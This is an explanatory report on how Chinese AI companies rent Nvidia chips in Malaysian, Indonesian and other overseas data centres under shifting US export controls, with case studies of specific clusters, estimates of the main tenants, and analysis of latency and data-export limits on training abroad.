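# Chinese AI companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and its effect on Chinese models

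## Why do Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips abroad?

Since October 2022, the United States has barred Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, from selling its most powerful chips to China. Chinese companies still use these chips, partly by renting them in other countries. They lease servers in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand and build or run their AI models there over a network, so the chips never enter China. Companies that do this include Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. The industry treated the practice as lawful for several years. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began to require licences for large rentals.

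### What AI chips do

The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and building or using it involves almost nothing but multiplication and addition. AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed for video games because those require much the same arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs nearly a quadrillion operations a second.

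Developers need that arithmetic both to train models and to run them. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This process repeats for weeks or months. The first and largest stage, pre-training, runs through trillions of words, and post-training then refines the model for conversation, coding or other uses. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference.

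Training a large model might take 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 would need about 800 years to do this, and ten thousand working together would need about a month. Each chip handles a share of the data or of the model, and at every step the chips have to exchange results before any of them can go on. Slow connections would leave expensive hardware idle, so a developer needs thousands of chips in one place with very fast links between them. A company can spread inference over slower or mixed hardware, because each user's question occupies only a few chips for a few seconds and doesn't depend on any other user's.

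US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number takes up). The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (1,979 × 8). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the new rule in the National Law Review, also gives this figure. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. In *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad cautions clients against classifying a chip by such advertised figures.

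Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. This unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the performance of the links within a cluster. The H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100e, although it has far more memory, which speeds up much real work. The table's values for the A100 and H20 are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds of 312 and 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. "Ban" is shorthand for a requirement to get a licence that the US government normally refuses.

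| Chip | TPP | H100e | US position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 0.32 | Ban from October 2022 (A100) and October 2023 (A800) |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 1 | Ban from October 2022 (H100) and October 2023 (H800) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | Restriction in April 2025, reversal in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 2.3 | Ban throughout |

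### How the controls tightened, 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some of the machinery for making them, and it ended sales of the A100 and H100 to China. BIS explained its reasons again a year later, saying that advanced AI models can help design weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

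The 2022 rule applied only to chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with the same processing speed as the restricted chips but slower links. They were legal to sell and good enough for large training runs, and Chinese companies bought them for a year.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. The new test dropped link speed, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, and put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under the strictest control. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that limit. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip, to stop buyers getting round the limit with many small, fast chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where a lower tier of control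 began, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would have been controlled. The H20 was weak for training, but its large memory made it useful for inference.

Two other changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) matter more for renting. BIS extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, so ByteDance could no longer buy H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore and install them there. BIS also expanded the list of destinations that needed a licence to more than 40 countries, including most of the Middle East, because it feared chips would be sent on to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list.

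Nvidia could sell the H20 in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted it too. In July the administration promised to license sales of the chip. By then, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was falling from a high of 95% towards almost zero, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews.

### Why renting stayed legal

Export controls apply to things that move, such as servers, software files and technical manuals. Someone who rents a computer in another country receives none of these. A company asked about this in 2008, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. There was an exception for providers who knew that the service would directly assist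 work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, and The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026 US controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers who could not have bought the chips.

In Southeast Asia, this allowed a deal in two lawful steps. A supplier shipped H100s to a Malaysian data-centre company, which needed no licence because the 2023 rule restricted neither the country nor the buyer. The Malaysian company then rented the computing power to a Chinese one, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. The same deal was much harder in the Gulf, where the shipment needed a licence. According to another law-firm summary on Mondaq, BIS usually attached a condition that no Chinese company could use the chips, in person or over a network.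 Much of Southeast Asia's appeal to Chinese customers therefore came from BIS's choice of which countries needed a licence. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips in these years.

The 2023 rule left it unclear whether these rentals needed a licence. It required one for exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether chips bought by a Malaysian landlord to serve a Chinese tenant were "for" the tenant. In November 2026 BIS surprised lawyers by asserting that they had been all along, if the tenant used more than half of the data centre's computing power. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, describes the earlier position on remote access as "less settled" and notes that BIS had been urging Congress to pass a Remote Access Security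 Act, which would have given it power over cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS probably would not have asked for this power if it believed it had been exercising it for years, and anyone who signed a lease in 2024 had little reason to read the rule as BIS now does.

The Biden administration tried to limit overseas capacity directly with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could keep importing chips with few formalities. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. All other countries, including the four Southeast Asian countries, were in a middle tier. Their imports required a licence, approved-buyer status with security conditions, or an exemption, and national allocations capped part of the supply. One exemption let a customer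 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 1,700 H100s, far too few for a leading model. The rule would have kept the stock of chips available for rent small and given BIS a say over who used them, though it did not forbid renting to Chinese companies as such.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but it did not replace it for eighteen months. BIS formally repealed the rule only in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it notes that it never enforced the rule.

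Alongside the announcement, BIS warned that a supplier could break existing law by exporting chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to a data centre that used chips it already held for such training, and to any American who supported it. Foreign companies that trained such models risked being added to the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. BIS did not treat training an ordinary commercial model for Alibaba or ByteDance as a violation, but the lawyers writing on Mondaq read the statement as a "red flag" that obliged suppliers to look more closely at their customers.

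### The H200 and Beijing's resistance

Chinese companies still had reason to rent chips abroad after December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, because US restrictions were not the only obstacle. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell but around six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, but the conditions were strict. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and buyers had to pass screening. Every chip also had to travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for independent testing, where it incurred a 25% tariff, before going on to China.

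The Chinese government was the next obstacle. It had already stopped its largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, on the grounds that domestic products were now as good. It mainly wants to build up a Chinese chip industry, which needs customers, and to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Officials in Beijing also feared that chips that had passed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

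Reports in 2026 repeatedly announced breakthroughs that turned out to be smaller than they looked. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reported that Beijing had given full approval, but later events contradict this. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, higher than the figure from May, and added that most of these licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland.

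By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

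A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CNA's figures imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, so 600,000 chips would cost more than $22 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the count may be too high. There is better evidence that tens of thousands of H200s have reached the mainland through approved channels, although Chinese companies wanted hundreds of thousands.

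### Why Chinese labs still want Nvidia for training

Beijing prefers Chinese processors for inference and tolerates some Nvidia chips for training, which matches what the companies themselves do. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times report, says most Chinese groups prefer Nvidia for training but increasingly use local chips for inference. They prefer Nvidia partly because Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities even in late 2026. Much of the remaining reason is software. Engineers have written most of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving a training run to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting that code, and risks a fault that halts thousands of processors at once. For inference, a company can adapt a finished model to a new chip once and then run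 it many times.

Prices also suggest that Chinese demand for Nvidia chips is strong. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which no licence covers. These are one person's figures for an unofficial market, but orders through open channels have also been large. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

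Filling an overseas data centre with Chinese chips is not easy either. In the same May 2025 announcement, BIS advised that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese AI chips, anywhere in the world risked violating US export law, because Huawei probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. A Malaysian operator that depends on American suppliers therefore has good reason to avoid them.

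Renting Nvidia chips abroad avoided most of these difficulties. The tenant needed no import permit from Beijing or export licence from Washington, and could use newer hardware than the H200. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training by Chinese companies had risen steadily after the H20 restriction of April 2025, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek instead trained in China, using Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans, with Huawei engineers stationed at its headquarters.

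Besides training models in Southeast Asia, Alibaba and ByteDance use data centres there to serve their cloud customers outside China. But Chinese law bars the companies from sending private data out of the country. When a Chinese bank or hospital wants a model adapted to its own records, that training has to happen in China, on whatever chips are available there.

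## How does a company in China use chips in Malaysia or Indonesia?

Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and a Chinese AI developer. Nvidia sells chips to a manufacturer that builds them into servers. Another company buys the servers and puts them in a data centre, which it may own or rent space in. The Chinese developer then rents the computing power. It gets accounts on the machines, storage for its data and, in larger deals, sole use of particular servers for the length of the contract, but it owns no hardware. People who described the practice in The Irish Times said the companies that own and run the data centres are typically not Chinese.

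### Three kinds of contract

The simplest contract is an ordinary cloud account. The customer picks a type of server and pays by the hour until the work is done, and then the provider rents the same machines to someone else. This suits experiments, inference with uneven demand, and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised dataset). A long training run needs thousands of neighbouring chips at once, and a developer with this kind of account can't be sure of getting them.

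For long runs, a developer leases a whole cluster for years, often before it is built. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power on contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Long contracts protect the cluster's owner, who pays for the servers upfront and may struggle to find another tenant once the chips are old.

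Investors like a data centre to have customers before they fund it. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before it bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office who invested $5 million, recalled the argument that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up". Banks also look for customers before they lend. When Nvidia halted server shipments to the region in November 2026, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

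A Chinese company can also lease a cluster planned for another customer before it opens. In early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over the lease on 200 AI servers in a Malaysian data centre that had been meant for an American cloud provider.

Asia Times reports that Chinese technology companies can either buy computing power in Southeast Asia or install their own server cabinets there. In the second arrangement, called colocation, the data centre supplies only space, power and cooling, and somebody else brings the servers. The US ban on selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese companies also applies abroad, so servers containing those chips normally have to belong to a partner from another country, which lets the Chinese company use them.

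Speedmatrix is the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling. It rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and chips, an arrangement called colocation, according to a ministry statement in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Malaysia requires no permit to import this equipment. YTL Power, a Malaysian utility, had set aside 100 megawatts of its 500-megawatt site at Kulai for AI, but switched 80 of those to colocation after demand for space surged, TechNode Global reported in 2025.

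A colocation landlord may know little about the computing in its building, because its contract is with the owner of the servers. Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia does ask its cloud partners for some information about customers, and caps their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That is just below the 50% threshold at which BIS now considers chips in a data centre to be "for" a Chinese tenant.

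### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, from November 2025, follows one chip deal through every company involved. Nvidia supplied its Blackwell-generation GB200 chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese technology group, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, saying it had worked on military supercomputers. Nvidia can't do business with Inspur, but the restriction didn't cover Aivres, because it is an American company and isn't on the list itself.

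In mid-2024 Aivres began negotiating with the cloud business of Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, a joint venture between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. Indosat is Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator and was Nvidia's first cloud partner in the country, according to Fortune (2026). Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million, with 72 chips in each rack and 2,304 in total.

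Indosat placed the order only after Aivres had helped it find a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that sells AI products for finance and health care. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai and used to work at Alibaba, one of INF's backers. Representatives of Fudan took part in the negotiations, but INF signed the contract.

By October 2025, technicians were installing the racks in a building in Jakarta. INF was to train models there for finance and for scientific work such as drug discovery. Indosat said that INF had no physical access to the chips and that the deal would support applications for Indonesia and Southeast Asia. The Journal did not report the rent, the length of the lease or any finished model.

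The hardware costs about $43,000 a chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the rack. Spread over five to seven years of continuous use, that is 70 cents to a dollar an hour per chip. Indosat would have to charge more rent than this to cover electricity, staff and interest, and to make a profit.

If each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, as the B200 is, the cluster equals about 5,300 H100s. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That is a fair comparison with the largest American training runs, which use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But at 40% of its peak speed, the Jakarta cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about 55 days. INF could therefore train a large model there from scratch, though not one that rivals the biggest.

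The evidence for this deal is unusually good because Indosat confirmed on the record that it had a deal with INF, though the price and the number of racks come from unnamed people who knew the contract. The Journal reported that the chips were in Jakarta, but Asia Times later wrongly summarised its report as saying that the servers went on to China. The Journal found no evidence that anyone had broken US law. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal so long as INF did not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF said that it did no military research.

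US officials would probably have examined the sale under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. At 36,000 TPP a chip, the order totalled about 83 million TPP, three times what the rule let one customer receive in a year without a licence. Thea Kendler, who helped run export controls under President Biden, told the Journal that the rule would have let officials look at the customer, its reasons for buying and the exporter. Without the rule, the companies involved in the sale had to check one another.

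Aivres had many orders larger than INF's. It exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Asia Times. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, and INF's racks made up at most about 3% of that $3 billion. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed company, but Inspur's one-third stake in Aivres was too small for the rule to apply.

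### The hard drives in Kuala Lumpur

The account of the Jakarta cluster ends before any training began. Huang and Lin describe the later stages in another case, involving a Chinese company they do not name. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Shilov, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, estimates that the servers held at most 2,400 chips, or eight each. If they were H100s, the cluster had a little under half the computing power of INF's.

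The company first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, when Nvidia and its vendors were auditing the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian subsidiary instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The tenant's name on a lease therefore may not reveal who is using the servers, which is one reason estimates of Chinese use vary so much.

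Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks improving the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. In Malaysia, the engineers loaded the data onto the servers for training. A training program normally saves a copy of the model's weights at intervals so that it can restart after a fault, and the last copy is the finished model. The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the weights.

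Once a developer has the weights, it can run the model in China without the chips that produced them, using any suitable processors it has, including Chinese ones. Weights also take up little space compared with the training data. Each weight is usually two bytes, so 500 gigabytes can hold up to 250 billion of them, enough for a large model.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts the training data at 4.8 petabytes, counting 80 terabytes for each of the 60 drives. The Journal's wording suggests 80 terabytes in total, or an ordinary 1.3 terabytes per drive. The largest hard disks on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes each.

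The engineers flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, and the transfer time depends on the connection's average speed. The table uses an assumed size of 500 gigabytes for the results.

| Sustained speed | 80 terabytes of training data | 500 gigabytes of results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 74 days | 11 hours |
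| 1 gigabit a second | 7.4 days | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 18 hours | 7 minutes |

The company expected an online transfer to take months, which implies a speed of roughly 100 megabits a second or less. Flights to Southeast Asia from Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Shanghai take four to six hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, and Beijing is a little farther away. If filling the drives, travelling and emptying them took two days, the data moved at an average of 3.7 gigabits a second. Flying therefore made sense for this company, though it would have made little sense for one with a ten-gigabit link. The company could have sent the results home overnight even on the slow connection.

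Video and images take up far more room than text. A developer with a one-gigabit link could send the text for pre-training a large language model in under a week, since ten trillion English words, at about six bytes each, come to 60 terabytes. It could also download public web pages straight to the servers in Malaysia. Most Chinese companies probably don't move their data in suitcases of hard drives.

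### What Malaysia's government found

On 18 June 2025, a few days after the Journal's report, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry said it was checking whether the Chinese company had broken any local law (Bernama, *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*). Most of the statement gave reasons why the company might not have. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act, and data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. The ministry said Malaysia was neutral on other countries' unilateral sanctions, but it advised companies to respect any that applied to their international business.

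China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to follow local laws. It also objected to anyone "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Malaysia has announced no breach of its laws in the hard-drive case. In July 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said investigators had found no evidence of large-scale chip smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). His statement doesn't address the hard-drive case, because the engineers moved data rather than chips. The same month, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, which doesn't affect rentals in which the chips stay in Malaysia.

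Malaysia's later plans also focus on hardware. In November 2026 the government was drafting a law to make data-centre operators disclose their identities, sites, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET. The minister did not list customers' names among the required disclosures. Malaysian regulators took up remote use only after the new US rule. By 1 December the government had told operators with advanced chips to follow that rule, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

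### Does distance rule out large-scale training?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips abroad in its estimate of China's total computing power, but says that Chinese companies probably can't use them for large-scale training "due to latency requirements" (latency is the delay before a signal arrives). The article gives no figures to support this, and a reader who disputed it in the comments is right about the arrangements in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur.

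Beijing is about 4,350 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 43 thousandths of a second for the round trip. Between chips 100 metres apart in one building, the round trip takes about a millionth of a second. If the chips training a model were split evenly between the two cities, they would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

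The amount of data would be a bigger problem than the delay. With ordinary training methods, a model with 100 billion weights produces about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step, assuming two bytes per weight. A ten-gigabit-per-second link would take 160 seconds to carry them, while the step itself might take only a few seconds.

A rented cluster avoids both problems because all its chips are in one place. Nvidia designed the GB200 rack, the type Indosat bought for INF, for fast, low-delay communication between chips, according to CRN Asia's *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center*. The engineers in China only have to send the program and some commands, then watch readings such as the model's error rate and reports of faulty chips. A delay of a tenth of a second in sending or receiving these makes no difference to a run that lasts weeks. The data centre's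 staff can replace broken parts.

Tan calls cloud computing "more than sufficient for training frontier models", and the reported training runs of Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia support this. ChinaTalk's doubt is more reasonable if it is about using all the rented chips together. A developer could not easily combine them for a single run because they are in many buildings in several countries, so the size of a run depends on how many chips a company can rent on one site.

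Latency isn't much of an obstacle to inference either. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so a user in China would hardly notice the extra delay from a server in Malaysia.

### The data that has to stay in China

The reader who disputed ChinaTalk's claim thought China's restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger barrier to training abroad. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions, and the largest transfers need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The law is somewhat less strict than the flat ban that industry insiders described in The Irish Times. Still, a company that wants to adapt a model to a client's records may find it easier to keep the work in China.

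Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre developer GDS Holdings, made the process sound much freer. He told Asia Times that "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model back. GDS has a financial interest in this business because it owns a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centres in Malaysia's Johor state and on the Indonesian island of Batam.

Both accounts can be true, because they may refer to different data. Pre-training relies heavily on public web pages, books and computer code, which a company can generally use abroad without involving its customers' records. Post-training combines material that can be used abroad freely, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises, with material that is much harder to move, such as Chinese users' conversations with a chatbot. A developer can pre-train a model in Malaysia, bring the weights back to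 China and train on the private data there, using chips in China for only this last and much smaller part of the work. Huang and Lin did not report whether the spreadsheets in the engineers' suitcases contained personal records.

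## Which Chinese companies use these data centres, and which models were trained there?

Among Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the largest reported rentals of AI chips outside China. Reports about ByteDance and Tencent give chip numbers, prices and locations, mostly from unnamed people or from analysts who track data-centre construction. There is much less evidence of what the companies do with the chips. The main reports don't link any specific version of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao to a specific data centre in Southeast Asia, and some of the hardware is outside the region.

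| Tenant | Supplier and place | Hardware | Position in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | Perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents | In use, size unconfirmed | Analysts' estimates |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | Number installed unknown | Anonymous sources |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 B200 | In use | Company filings |
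| Alibaba | Unnamed suppliers, Southeast Asia | Nvidia chips, number unknown | In use for training in late 2025 | Two anonymous sources |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200 | In use since about December 2025 | Anonymous sources, and a filing that omits Tencent's name |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000 chips of unknown type | Cancelled | Anonymous sources |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Due to open in early 2027 | Anonymous sources and internal documents |

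### What the Financial Times's sources claimed

The main evidence that Chinese companies train leading models in Southeast Asia is the Financial Times report of November 2025. Its two sources said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in the region, and that offshore training had increased since April 2025. The version that The Irish Times published does not cite these sources as naming any model version, site or data centre owner, or as saying how many chips were used or how much training took place abroad.

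The same report describes Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao as among the best models in the world. These are the companies' main language models, so the sources presumably meant some version of each. Tan went further in May 2026, writing that the two companies "seem to have primarily relied on" Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models, but gave no new evidence for "primarily".

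An unnamed data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the region was "an obvious choice" for cutting-edge training, though an operator there has a commercial interest in saying so. Alibaba and ByteDance did not comment. Both companies had a strong motive to train there, and at least ByteDance had large numbers of suitable chips in the region. Both therefore very likely trained language models there in 2025, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of their training this was.

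### ByteDance

ByteDance appears to rent more computing power abroad than any other Chinese company. Its best-known supplier is Oracle, the American software and cloud company. ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to two people cited in Gardizy's article *China's Nvidia Loophole* in The Information.

In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He added in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode on the AI Diffusion Rule, that much of Malaysia's new data-centre capacity was for ByteDance, either directly or through companies such as Oracle.

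In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball named ByteDance as Oracle's largest GPU customer in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, and credited the partnership with turning Johor into the world's second-largest AI hub. They expected the two companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. They presented much of this as belief, saying for example that it is "widely believed" that most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia goes to ByteDance.

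One forecast, which drew on SemiAnalysis's work, put the cluster at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip, about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so this is roughly 570,000 H100e. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has less than a hundredth of that computing power.

A rough comparison with a smaller project in Indonesia suggests that the forecast 600 to 700 megawatts would be enough for 250,000 chips. Tencent is due to rent about 6,000 GB300 chips there, which will take up nearly half of the site's first 24 megawatts, according to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the building's other power use. At that rate, 600 to 700 megawatts could run 300,000 to 350,000 such chips.

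However, a forecast of electrical capacity gives only an upper limit on how many chips could run, and the cluster may contain older chips or ordinary servers. The estimates also aren't independent, since all of them trace back to SemiAnalysis. They are good evidence that ByteDance is a very large tenant in Johor, but weak evidence for any exact number of chips. They don't show how ByteDance divides the chips between training models, running them and choosing videos for TikTok users.

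ByteDance also rents data-centre space directly. It is by far the largest customer, by committed power, of DayOne, the developer part-owned by GDS, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who rank Oracle second. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, puts ByteDance's planned capacity in Johor Bahru and Kulai at 960 megawatts by 2027. This total may include some of the space that holds Oracle's chips, so adding the two figures together could count some capacity twice. ServerNews also wrongly reports that the Remote Access Security Act became law in early 2026, which is a reason for caution about its other claims.

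Because the US restricts what ByteDance can buy, this space must hold a partner's servers, chips ByteDance bought earlier, or hardware the rules allow.

#### The Aolani cluster

The largest ByteDance project with a reported chip count is Aolani Cloud's cluster in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan in March 2026, citing people familiar with it. The plan involved about 500 "Blackwell computing systems" with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*.

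Each "system" must be a rack, since 500 ordinary eight-chip servers would hold only 4,000 chips, while 500 racks of 72 hold exactly 36,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies the product as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the same type of rack Indosat bought for INF Tech. Aivres again supplied the racks. The price comes to about $69,000 a chip, 60% more than Indosat paid. It may include networking and storage, or prices may have risen.

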